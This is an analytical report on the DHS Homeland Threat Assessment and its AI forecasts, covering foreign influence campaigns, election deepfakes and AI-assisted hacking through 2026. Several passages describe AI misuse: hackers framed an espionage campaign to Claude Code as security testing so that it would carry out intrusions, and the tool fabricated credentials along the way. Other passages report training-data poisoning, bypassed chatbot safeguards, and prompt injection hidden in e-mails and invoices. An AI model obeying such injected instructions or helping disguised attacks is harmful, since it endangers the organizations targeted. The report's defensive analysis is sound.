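# The DHS Homeland Threat Assessment and What It Says About Artificial Intelligence

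## What the report is, how it is made and which editions exist

The Homeland Threat Assessment (HTA) is a public report in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes the main threats it expects inside the United States over the next year. It covers terrorism, drugs, foreign influence campaigns, migration, attacks on infrastructure and economic espionage. Three editions are known, from October 2020, September 2023 and October 2024. The last two are named for the following year, so the September 2023 report is the 2024 edition and the October 2024 report is the 2025 edition. The 2024 edition has no separate section on artificial intelligence. In it, the department says AI makes existing threats worse, mainly by helping foreign governments with propaganda and helping hackers break into computer systems.

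Congress created DHS in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, by combining agencies from across the government. The first edition, DHS's *Homeland Threat Assessment* (2020), puts the department's staff at more than 240,000, in jobs ranging from border and aviation security to disaster response, cybersecurity and chemical plant inspection. The department's intelligence office, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A), leads the writing of the HTA and belongs to the US intelligence community, the group of agencies that includes the CIA. According to CBS News' *DHS to cut 75% of staff in its intelligence office*, I&A is the only member of that community tasked with sharing threat information with state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

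In 2020, DHS said the purpose of the Homeland Threat Assessment was to provide "the American people with an overview" of the information DHS employees gather for the Secretary. The 2025 edition also aims to help federal, state and local agencies prepare for and respond to threats, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Publishes 2025 Homeland Threat Assessment*.

The HTA is separate from the similarly named Annual Threat Assessment (ATA), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues each year for the whole intelligence community. ODNI's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) presents the community's "collective insights" on threats to American interests "anywhere in the world". The HTA is one department's work and covers threats "at and inside our borders". It also draws on what border agents and other front-line staff see in their jobs,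 which is not intelligence in the usual sense. The two reports are not fully independent, because I&A belongs to the community whose views the ATA collects. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than it may look.

### From intelligence to a public text

The 2020 edition gives the fullest account of how the department makes the report. I&A and the intelligence offices of the department's agencies review intelligence from all sources and pick out the leading threats. I&A then narrows the list to those its analysts consider most likely and capable of significantly affecting US security. The operational agencies add what they have learned from dealing with these threats daily, and the department's Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans adds its views. The method note in DHS's *Homeland Threat Assessment* for 2024 is much shorter and credits insights from the department, the intelligence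 community and other, unnamed "critical homeland security stakeholders".

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Office of Intelligence and Analysis Should Improve Strategic Oversight of Intelligence Enterprise* (2025) describes a network in which I&A leads the intelligence offices of nine other parts of the department, including Customs and Border Protection, the Coast Guard, the Transportation Security Administration and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. GAO found that I&A had no process for identifying the right experts in the other offices to review its intelligence products, and analysts said that errors had resulted. I&A finished a list of such experts in June 2025, after all three public editions of the assessment had come out. The finding concerns I&A's products in general,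 and GAO cautioned that its discussion groups do not represent all analysts.

A whistleblower alleged in 2020 that department leaders had told I&A to play down white supremacist violence and play up Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, to match President Trump's rhetoric. *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report by Democrats on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, recounts the episode. If there was such pressure, it did not remove white supremacist violence from the first edition. Acting Secretary Chad Wolf wrote in the foreword that he was "particularly concerned" about white supremacist extremists, though anarchist violence at that year's protests got more space.

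The resulting report is unclassified and contains many judgments but few sources. A typical passage opens with a forecast, followed by bullet points of supporting incidents. In the 2024 edition, for example, DHS counted three fatal attacks by domestic violent extremists since January 2022, with 21 deaths, but identified only the shooting in Allen, Texas. The footnotes in that section define terms and cite no documents. Wolf called the first edition "as close as the American people will get" to seeing what the Secretary sees, and for most readers that is probably right. They cannot inspect the evidence, so they can only compare the forecasts with what happened later, and to do that they need to know what the forecasting words mean.

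### What "probably" commits the department to

US intelligence analysts state probability in a fixed vocabulary called estimative language. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the rules for it, offering two parallel sets of terms and giving each pair a percentage range.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
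| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain(ly) | nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" and "probably" therefore mean the same thing. The directive discourages analysts from mixing the two sets of terms, and a product that mixes them must include a disclaimer that the terms express the same probability. Confidence is separate from the likelihood of an event and concerns the evidence and logic behind the judgment. Analysts may not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence.

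Neither the page on structure in the HTA's 2020 edition nor the method note in its 2024 edition includes the probability scale or a disclaimer, although both editions mix "likely" with "probably". The directive applies to I&A as a member of the intelligence community, so its ranges are the best available guide to what these words mean. The guide is imperfect because only two of the ten intelligence offices in the department's network, I&A and the Coast Guard's, belong to that community. Analysts may also not follow the directive closely. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, reports that only a tiny fraction used the directive's framework, and that analysts write "likely" because the word works better than a percentage.

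Writing about hostile foreign governments in the 2024 edition, DHS judged that the spread of new AI and cyber tools "probably will help these actors bolster their malign information campaigns", because synthetic text, images and audio are becoming cheaper and better. On the directive's scale, "probably" means a 55 to 80 percent chance. The edition looks one year ahead, so the forecast runs to about late 2024. DHS did not state how confident it was in the judgment.

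A single miss would not show that the estimate was wrong. Something with a 70 percent chance fails to happen three times in ten, so the estimate might still have been sound even if foreign campaigns had gained nothing from AI that year. A fair test has to pool many forecasts of the same strength. Out of twenty independent judgments that use "likely" or "probably", about 11 to 16 should come true. If only six did, the department was overconfident, and if all twenty did, it was underconfident, because even with an 80 percent chance for each, all twenty would come true only about one time in ninety.

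The forecast's outcome is harder to interpret than its probability because "help" and "bolster" have no threshold. If one AI-made video is enough, the forecast had already come true when the department published it, since the same page lists Chinese and Russian examples from April and June 2023. If "bolster" means that campaigns reached or persuaded more Americans, the forecast could fail. Evidence against it might include platform data showing that AI-made posts drew no more attention than older material, or an investigation finding that operators kept using human writers because the tools saved them nothing. Under Directive 203, analysts should reduce ambiguity about the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome. Read in context, the forecast is reasonably clear about likelihood and timing, but its description of the outcome is poorly defined.

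### The editions and their layout

The 2020 edition has seven chapters, one for each kind of threat. The department organized the 2024 edition around four of its missions instead: public safety and security, border and immigration security, critical infrastructure security, and economic security. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, health care and elections, whose failure would cause widespread harm.

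| Chapter in the 2020 edition | Main place of the subject in the 2024 edition |
|---|---|
| Cyber | Critical infrastructure; economic security |
| Foreign influence | Public safety |
| Economic security | Economic security |
| Terrorism | Public safety |
| Transnational criminal organizations | Border and immigration; public safety (drugs) |
| Illegal immigration | Border and immigration |
| Natural disasters | No section; the executive summary treats disasters as compounding other threats |

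After the change, cyber threats no longer had their own chapter. The department put sabotage and spying against infrastructure in one section and financially motivated hacking in another. It also split elections, putting foreign propaganda under public safety and threats to election systems under critical infrastructure. Readers following AI across the editions have to look in several places.

The 2025 edition came out on October 2, 2024. Its summary, quoted in Security Management's *U.S. Homeland Security Said Threat of Domestic and Foreign Terrorism Remains High*, names the same four areas. The magazine also reported that the public safety part again covers terrorism, drugs, influence operations and transnational repression, in which governments harass dissidents beyond their own borders.

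The 2024 edition changed the report's function as well as its layout. Until then, DHS had described the terrorism threat level in bulletins of the National Terrorism Advisory System, its public alert service. DHS announced that the annual HTA would now be the main regular statement of that level, and that it would keep the bulletins for specific or imminent threats and for changes in the level. The 2024 edition forecast that the threat from extremists radicalized in the United States would stay high and largely unchanged since the May 2023 bulletin. Under this arrangement, if DHS publishes no HTA in a given year, the public gets no routine statement on terrorism that year.

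The department calls the report annual, but almost three years separate the first edition from the second, and no public edition from 2021 or 2022 has surfaced. The journalist Ken Klippenstein, in *Leaked Doc*, describes the HTA as an annual assessment that the department has prepared since 2020. Internal editions may exist for the missing years, but his description is only weak evidence of them.

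### The 2026 draft and the halt in publication

In January 2026 Klippenstein wrote mainly about a leaked draft of the 2026 edition, marked "For Official Use Only", a label for unclassified material that officials do not want to release generally. The draft keeps the four mission sections. It calls domestic violent extremists "the most active terrorist attackers and plotters" of recent years and predicts that this will continue in 2026. Among their motives it lists "class-based or economic grievances", a phrase that it does not define and that Klippenstein had not found in any earlier edition. It says that foreign groups such as ISIS are less capable than before, but that the threat from people in the United States inspired by such groups is at its highest in five years. It also singles out mass-casualty attacks as a concern for 2026, the year of the World Cup and the 250th anniversary of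 the Declaration of Independence.

Klippenstein reads this as a turn against the American public by a department that used to concentrate on borders, drugs and infrastructure. The earlier editions only partly support that reading. The executive summary for 2024 opens with terrorism, "both foreign and domestic", and domestic extremists carried out most of the attacks counted in that edition. The phrase about economic grievances may well be new, but the department was already paying attention to domestic extremism. Klippenstein's account lists cyber threats and small drones among familiar dangers but does not mention AI, so how the draft treats AI will remain unknown unless the full text comes out.

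The department had still not published the edition two months later. The Independent's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026), which followed up a Washington Post story, reported on March 17 that no HTA had appeared in President Trump's second term. The United States was then in the third week of its war with Iran, and there had been several violent attacks at home. Tom Warrick, a former counterterrorism official at the department, called the silence "baffling". The department told the Post that federal law enforcement was coordinating with local officials and giving them critical intelligence, which does not explain why the report was missing.

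The department had not issued any new advisory bulletins either. Its last one, issued in June 2025 during the war between Israel and Iran, expired that September. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained in late April that nearly a year had passed without another. Federal warnings did not stop altogether. ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) reported one in September 2026 about foreign terrorist groups encouraging attacks. But no new HTA has appeared since March, and the Senate Democrats' report of July 2026 still relied on the 2025 edition for the department's view of the threat. Going by the earlier timetable, the 2026 edition was due in autumn 2025 and the next one in autumn 2026.

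### Staff losses at I&A

Over the same period, the office that writes the HTA shrank. In July 2025, CBS News reported a plan to cut I&A from about 1,000 full-time employees to 275. A department spokesperson confirmed the cuts and said they would remove "redundant positions and non-critical programs". Police associations objected that the cuts could keep vital intelligence from local officers. The department put the plan on hold within days, then reduced the office's staff more gradually. By May 2026, the office had around 550 employees, according to an anonymous source in Nextgov's *House panel approves slate of DHS intelligence reform bills* (2026).

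Rep. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote on September 1, 2026 that I&A "has lost nearly half its workforce" under the Trump administration. His letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) gives no source for the figure, but the figure is consistent with Nextgov's numbers. No reply from the department has surfaced, so its July 2025 statement is the closest available response.

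I&A's future form is also undecided. The administration wants to merge it with several management offices into one unit under the Secretary, Nextgov reported, while the House committee has approved seven bipartisan bills to clarify the office's role, improve its training and update public threat warnings. In late 2025 the House Intelligence Committee privately considered barring I&A from gathering or analyzing intelligence. Under that rule, the office could pass on other agencies' findings but could not write the HTA as it did in 2020. Staff losses may have contributed to the halt in publication, but they cannot be the whole reason, because the department had a draft with all four sections by January 2026, after many of the cuts.

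## AI in foreign influence operations and elections

DHS has predicted since 2020 that foreign governments would use AI to influence Americans, and by the 2024 election Russia, Iran and China were all doing so. There is much less evidence that AI helped their campaigns reach more people, and no good evidence that it decided an election.

### The forecasts, 2020 to 2024

The influence chapter of the 2020 edition mentions AI once, in a box on Russian methods. DHS wrote that Russian actors "probably will leverage artificial intelligence" to automate the making and spreading of divisive memes. Russian operators had already mass-produced picture memes known as "demotivators", some of them presented as the work of US activist groups, so DHS was predicting the automation of an existing practice. The AI fakes now known from the 2020 election campaign came from China and Iran. Operatives from both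 countries prepared fake audio or video in the last weeks before the vote but never released it, CNN (2024) reported. Some US officials who saw the intelligence at the time were unimpressed.

The 2024 edition goes much further. Its main forecast is that AI will "probably" help hostile governments by making synthetic text, images and audio cheaper and better. DHS reasons that chatbots can produce large amounts of idiomatic English, which lets foreign operators post more and sound more credible. A separate box on the election says Russia, China and Iran "are likely to use AI technologies" to improve the quality and breadth of influence operations aimed at Americans.

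On May 17, 2024, I&A sent state and local officials a bulletin on generative AI and the coming election. *DHS warns of threats to election posed by artificial intelligence* (Margolin and Pezenik, 2024) quotes its main judgment, that the tools "likely provide both domestic and foreign threat actors with enhanced opportunities for interference". The bulletin is more concrete than the public editions of the assessment. It described fake recordings claiming that a polling station had closed or changed its hours, and warned that a well-timed fake could mislead voters before officials had time to correct it, and might even provoke violence.

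I&A's example was a robocall in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire voters to skip the Democratic primary. A New Orleans magician told CNN that he had made it for a consultant to Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger, so the best-known AI fake of the campaign up to that point was American. I&A also thought a large-scale attack on the election "less likely", because of the risk of detection and because thousands of local offices run US elections separately. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, told election officials in its guidance *Risk in Focus* that generative AI would probably bring no new risks in 2024 but might amplify old ones.

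The 2025 edition came out five weeks before the vote. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, DHS no longer hedged its prediction: "Adversarial states will continue to use AI in their malign influence campaigns". It explained that AI "lowers technical thresholds" and helps foreign governments personalize messages and produce them in bulk. DHS also reported that Russian actors had used generative AI to build fake websites resembling American news outlets, according to Hesson's *Russia, Iran, China expected to use AI*. RFE/RL's *U.S. Says Biggest Election Influence Threats Come From Russia, Iran, China* describes DHS's Iranian example, without mentioning AI, as people posing online as activists to encourage protests over Gaza.

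### What the department's examples support

These forecasts depend on a chain of causes that DHS leaves partly unstated. AI makes content cheaper, so foreign governments produce more of it and improve its quality. The extra content then reaches more Americans, and some of them change their beliefs or their votes. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a campaign could publish ten times as many articles and still have no readers, or its articles could be widely read without changing anyone's mind.

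The 2024 edition describes two foreign cases. In one, DHS wrote that in April 2023 a Chinese government-controlled news site "using a generative AI platform" pushed an old false claim that the United States was running a laboratory in Kazakhstan to make biological weapons for use against China. DHS cited no source, but the details match a *China Daily* video of April 12. *Beijing Deploys ChatGPT to Advance 'Biolabs' Disinformation Narrative* (Wang, 2023) described that video for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

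The part Wang attributes to AI is small. In the video, ChatGPT is asked in Chinese who Kazakhstan set up the laboratory with, and it replies that the US Department of Defense funded it. The United States had helped pay for the laboratory, but by 2020, according to the Kazakh government, Kazakhstan owned it outright and paid all its costs. The reply shown did not mention weapons. *China Daily* was using the chatbot to lend authority to a story that had been circulating since at least 2021, rather than to produce propaganda cheaply.

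The Russian case is weaker still. DHS said that a social media account of the Russian state broadcaster RT shared a deepfake video in June 2023 that disparaged the US president and other Western leaders. This was probably the comic sketch described in MEMRI's *Russia Today Tweets Video Using AI To Mockingly Depict Western Leaders* (2023), which lasts about a minute and a half. In it, Biden and four European leaders fail to think of new sanctions against Russia, and the German chancellor asks ChatGPT for ideas. RT posted the video under its own name, and few viewers can have mistaken it for real footage. It shows that Russian state media had started using AI tools. DHS gave no audience figures for either case.

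Better evidence was emerging the same month DHS published the edition. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University later exposed DC Weekly, a fake American news site, as part of a Russian operation. Until September 20, 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites, mainly RT and the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit. After that date, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Some published articles still contained notes from the model that revealed its instructions, such as to be cynical about the US government and NATO.

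In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) treated the switch as a natural experiment. They analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that daily output after the switch was 2.4 times that of the busier part of the earlier period. They also ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten articles on the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Reading either kind made people agree more with the article's claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

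So AI let the operators produce more content without making it better or worse. GPT-3 is several generations old, and a current model might do better. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may also have changed other things in September 2023. The survey showed people the articles directly, so it didn't measure how many Americans would have come across them on their own.

DC Weekly reached a large audience with a few stories. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its false claim that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the AI-written articles mostly served to make the site look like a working newsroom, so that readers would believe a small number of carefully crafted lies. Fake US news sites of the kind DHS cited in the 2025 edition would help a campaign in the same way. This is a plausible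 benefit of AI, though a smaller one than "more credible messages".

### The 2024 election

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) reported that all three governments had used AI, as DHS had forecast. Russia had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Iranian actors had used AI to help write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. China had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but not to target the election's outcome. Like the ATA, the update is not a fully independent check on DHS, but its findings are specific and each is tied to a named country.

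ODNI was much more cautious about AI's effects so far. It said AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations", and an ODNI official called it "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool", Michigan Public (2024) reported. Officials also said that foreign actors lagged in making fakes that could fool existing detection tools, according to CyberScoop. ODNI thought the danger depended on whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions in commercial AI tools, build advanced models of their own, and target and distribute the results well. Making content more cheaply does little to help them reach an audience.

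One of the most widely seen Russian fakes of the campaign was a staged video that did not depend on AI. In it, a woman claimed that Vice President Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. Russian actors released the video through an invented San Francisco television channel, and it drew millions of views on X and TikTok, RFE/RL reported. In October, ODNI's *Election Security Update* (2024) attributed to Russia false claims that the Democratic vice-presidential candidate had engaged in illegal activity. It cited signs of manipulation in the material, which could have come from AI or ordinary editing.

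AI images were nonetheless common in American election posts on X. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined 24.7 million election posts from July to September 2024. Detection tools classed about 12 percent of the images and 1.4 percent of the texts as AI-made. Ten percent of the people who shared AI images accounted for 80 percent of those images.

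The text figure is uncertain. Both detectors scored 0.96 out of 1 in tests, which means about 4 percent of items were wrong if errors fall evenly on human and AI material. Misjudging just 1.4 percent of human-written posts would be enough to produce the entire text result. The image figure is more reliable, since the same error rate would still leave a true share of about 9 percent. But Chen and colleagues did not try to separate foreign operators from ordinary users, so they measured how much AI content Americans were sharing, not how much of it came from abroad.

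AI did not seem to make election memes more popular. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024) found that the meme format was associated with 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations more engagement, while AI content was associated with less. These are correlations, and less skilled posters may have relied more on AI. Still, one would expect the opposite if better images were winning larger audiences.

### The 2026 midterms

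By the midterms of November 3, 2026, AI had become an ordinary tool of American campaigning. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May, with about $20 million in spending. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 164 ads and just under $80 million by September 4. Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups sponsored 80 percent of the ads, and 69 percent had no AI disclaimer. In October, the project counted 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

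Some of that growth may come from closer searching, and the project considers its totals too low. The spending figure covers what sponsors paid to run the ads. AI may have made the ads cheaper to produce, but sponsors still had to pay to have them shown, which is hard for foreign governments to do covertly.

Detectable AI content also rose significantly in candidates' own material between 2023 and 2025, according to Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026). In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, they ran detection tools on websites, X posts and emails from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office. Campaigns often did not disclose the AI content, and challengers used more of it than incumbents. Candidates in states with laws on deceptive AI did not produce measurably less of it overall, though they produced modestly less in federal races. Most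 of those laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, so they do not prevent a campaign from having a chatbot write its policy page.

The DHS reports did not foresee lawful campaigns' use of synthetic material, which is no great failure, since they were about hostile governments and extremists. But the change affects the threat DHS did describe, because when a large share of lawful campaign material is synthetic, voters and officials can no longer infer much about who made something from signs of AI.

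Foreign campaigns also continued. For weeks before the vote, deepfake celebrities told Americans not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, who sit on the congressional intelligence committees, attributed an online campaign against congressional candidates to Russia. Both are Democrats, so their party was the target, but they also have access to classified intelligence.

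On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked and probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, Jessica Brandt wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. This makes the Kazakhstan case look more important than it did in 2023. *China Daily* had to show its audience a chatbot's answer, whereas people who asked a chatbot about Talarico could get the falsehood directly, from a source many of them trust. No edition of the HTA is known to have forecast this second way for a fake to reach an audience.

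In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an effort by Iranian operatives to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), the operatives used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write the stories, some of which legitimate outlets published. Oxford Analytica's *AI has enhanced China’s US disinformation campaigns* describes a cruder effort, in which China-linked accounts used OpenAI's models to write posts in English and Chinese, then had other fake accounts reply to make the posts look popular.

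Evidence about the effect on votes is mostly anecdotal. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that a candidate for mayor in Louisiana blamed his defeat partly on a deepfake ad, but research suggests that deepfakes do more to erode trust in elections and the media than to hurt any one candidate. No study of how the Russian videos affected voters has surfaced in the month since the midterms. An effect on a close race is possible but would be very hard to detect.

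### Protected speech and the federal retreat

A serious objection to work against foreign disinformation is that it may silence Americans. Foreign operators mostly amplify arguments that Americans are already having, so if officials ask platforms to remove a Russian theme, the platforms may also remove posts by citizens who sincerely hold the same view. The First Amendment protects those citizens even when they are wrong.

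In a footnote to the 2020 edition, DHS says that Americans who link to or quote material from foreign influence operations, or voice the same themes, "likely are engaging in First Amendment-protected activity" unless a foreign actor directs or controls them. DHS also cautions against assuming that divisive content is foreign without information tying it to a foreign actor. This test is sound because it depends on who is behind a message, not on what it says.

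The influence section of the 2024 edition has no such footnote, and its definitions are broader. In 2020 DHS defined misinformation as foreign use of false or misleading information. The 2024 definition covers any false or misleading information, regardless of intent or who spreads it, and DHS added "malinformation", which can be true. The section is still about foreign governments, but a critic could fairly say that its terms now covered ordinary Americans. AI makes the problem worse. Chen and colleagues found that the most influential spreaders of AI content on X leaned right, so a crackdown on all AI content would have mostly affected the right.

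The 2020 test can be slow to apply because tying a video to a foreign government can take weeks. I&A's bulletin warned that a late fake may succeed before anyone can answer it. Officials can reduce the conflict by publishing what they know about a fake's origin and leaving the post alone, as ODNI did in 2024.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held, without ruling on the merits, that people who accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts lacked standing to sue. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump issued an executive order accusing the previous administration of violating free speech under the guise of fighting misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, the same three terms that head the 2024 edition's influence section. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. That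 August, ODNI announced that it would break up its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt had once directed.

The subject also received less attention in public testimony. At the 2024 hearing on worldwide threats, intelligence leaders spoke at length about AI in influence operations, and one said generative AI would "lower the barrier" for actors with fewer resources. Defense One (2026) reported that the subject was no longer prominent at the 2026 hearing, and described the administration and the Republican party as having dismantled efforts against misinformation. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening by October 2026.

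Much of what the public now learns about foreign tactics comes from threat reports by technology companies and independent monitors. Tisler (2026) writes in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* that these reports offer only a glimpse. Companies see what happens on their own services and choose what to publish. In 2024, ODNI itself told voters which governments were behind particular fakes. In 2026, voters heard who was behind the campaign against Democratic candidates from two Democrats who talked to Politico, so Republican voters had an obvious reason to doubt the claim.

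## AI in cyberattacks, fraud, terrorism and weapons

DHS expected AI to "incrementally enhance" hacking in 2025. DHS was right that AI would help hackers, but by autumn 2026 they were using it to automate much of a break-in, from finding a target's weak points to stealing its data. DHS paid less attention to AI in fraud, where Americans reported $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025. Its statements on terrorism and weapons are brief, and little public evidence exists to test them.

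### Hacking in the three editions

The cyber chapter of the 2020 edition does not mention AI. DHS expected Russian hackers to use social engineering, publicly known flaws, badly configured networks and "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws the software maker has not yet fixed. The later debate about AI is largely over whether it gives hackers any new methods.

AI first appears as a hacking tool in the 2024 edition. DHS wrote that hackers "have begun testing the capabilities of AI-developed malware" against targets including pipelines and railways. It named no group, victim or incident, and "testing" could mean anything from a trial run to a real attack. DHS said only that the technology had "the potential" to make attacks larger, faster and harder to detect. In the executive summary, DHS made a stronger claim than the underlying section supports, writing that hackers were already using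 AI to build tools that let them "compromise more victims".

In the same edition, DHS also said under espionage that spies were using generative AI to improve social engineering. AI's usefulness is easier to see here because a phishing e-mail has to sound natural to trick the reader into opening a malicious link or giving up a password.

For 2025, DHS expected gradual improvement in malware, social engineering, vulnerability scanning and exploit tools. According to MeriTalk, DHS reasoned that generative AI cuts the time and resources needed to write phishing e-mails and run scans. It also suggested that defenders automate more of their own work. In all the passages MeriTalk quotes, AI helps a person with separate tasks rather than carrying an attack from one step to the next.

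### An AI-run spying campaign in 2025

That began to happen within the forecast year. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organizations, and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers presented the work to the model as legitimate security testing. It then looked for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

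"Incrementally" describes the results of this campaign quite well. Most of the attempts failed, and the hackers relied mainly on ordinary, freely available tools. The model also invented login details and presented public information as secret, so someone had to check its findings. But the word already understated how much of the work the model did. Anthropic could see the hackers' requests directly, so its account is good evidence of what they did. However, it was reporting on its own product, and one campaign cannot show how common this use of AI was.

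### The warnings of autumn 2026

DHS has not published an HTA for 2026, so the best evidence on whether hacking was still changing gradually comes from other agencies. Much of that evidence concerns a single program, ARTEX.

ARTEX is an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, in which an organization has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. Attackers were misusing it within weeks of its release in July 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Hacker News. The tool kept spreading after it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. By late November, a search had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after that date. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers.

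On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency blamed attack software like ARTEX, combined with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. It said AI was making attacks faster, larger, more persistent and cheaper, but that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new and the tools gave a typical attacker no capability they could not already get.

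The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar argument three weeks earlier. He said AI had made it possible to find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale, but had not "invented new ways to attack us". Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had by then seen a surge in discovered flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Either the situation changed quickly in November or investigators got better at recognizing AI in attacks already under way. Both are plausible, since the FBI had published its first guide to spotting ARTEX on November 13.

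The FBI followed on December 5 with a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a Trump administration executive order requires (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The warning describes a shift toward "largely automated cyberattacks", with campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure around the world. The bureau did not name victims or culprits or give the number of incidents. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal, state and local agencies and infrastructure organizations.

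The FBI lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords as signs that an AI agent is involved in these attacks. An ordinary script can also send requests very quickly, but it usually stops or repeats itself when something unexpected happens. Another of the FBI's clues is the word "artex", which may appear in file names or in the label that a program sends to a website. Attackers can easily remove the word, so investigators probably miss some cases.

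### Speed, scale and autonomy

The NCSC's position is close to what DHS wrote in 2024, and it has good support. The agency judges in its 2026 annual review (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026) that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup. The activity that the FBI links to the recent campaigns includes two old methods, trying common passwords on many accounts and searching for exposed login pages.

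But enough extra speed can change what a defender has to do. The FBI says AI-enabled attacks quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. Security teams often leave such mistakes for later because each one looks harmless by itself and a human attacker would need time and patience to combine them. The FBI now advises organizations to fix the weaknesses that lie on a path to important systems, instead of fixing the most severe ones first. It also recommends that systems automatically cancel stolen passwords and cut off affected machines, with people reviewing the decision afterwards, which makes sense only if human defenders are now too slow to respond first.

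Autonomy also removes a limit on the number of attacks. If each break-in requires a skilled person, a group can attack only as many organizations at once as it has skilled people. When software does most of that work, the group can use existing techniques to attack many more, including small organizations that were previously not worth the effort.

The claim that AI finds no new weaknesses may not last either. On December 1 the NCSC published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no planted flaw. Success in a test does not show that criminals can do the same to a real target. But only a week earlier, the NCSC had described AI attackers as exploiting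 familiar weaknesses, and the two statements are consistent only if the best models are ahead of the ones attackers mostly use.

"Incrementally" was therefore a fair description of most AI-assisted hacking in 2025, but it had become a poor one by the end of 2026. DHS's reasoning about time and cost has held up better. The clearest omission, at least in the passages MeriTalk quotes, is AI systems that choose their next step without human direction.

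### Attacks on AI systems

In the 2025 edition, DHS also gave an early warning that attackers had manipulated open-source data used to train AI models, which could make a model's answers biased or wrong. It saw this as a hazard of building AI into critical systems. It added that people had bypassed the safeguards meant to stop chatbots from giving out dangerous information.

By December 2026 the FBI was warning about an easier form of tampering, which does not require altering the training data. An attacker hides instructions in an e-mail, invoice or customer request, and a company's AI tool follows them when it reads the document. The FBI recommends requiring a person's approval before any system that reads outside material can make payments, alter records or change settings. DHS had identified the general risk of relying on AI that reads untrustworthy material, though it was considering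 a different method of attack.
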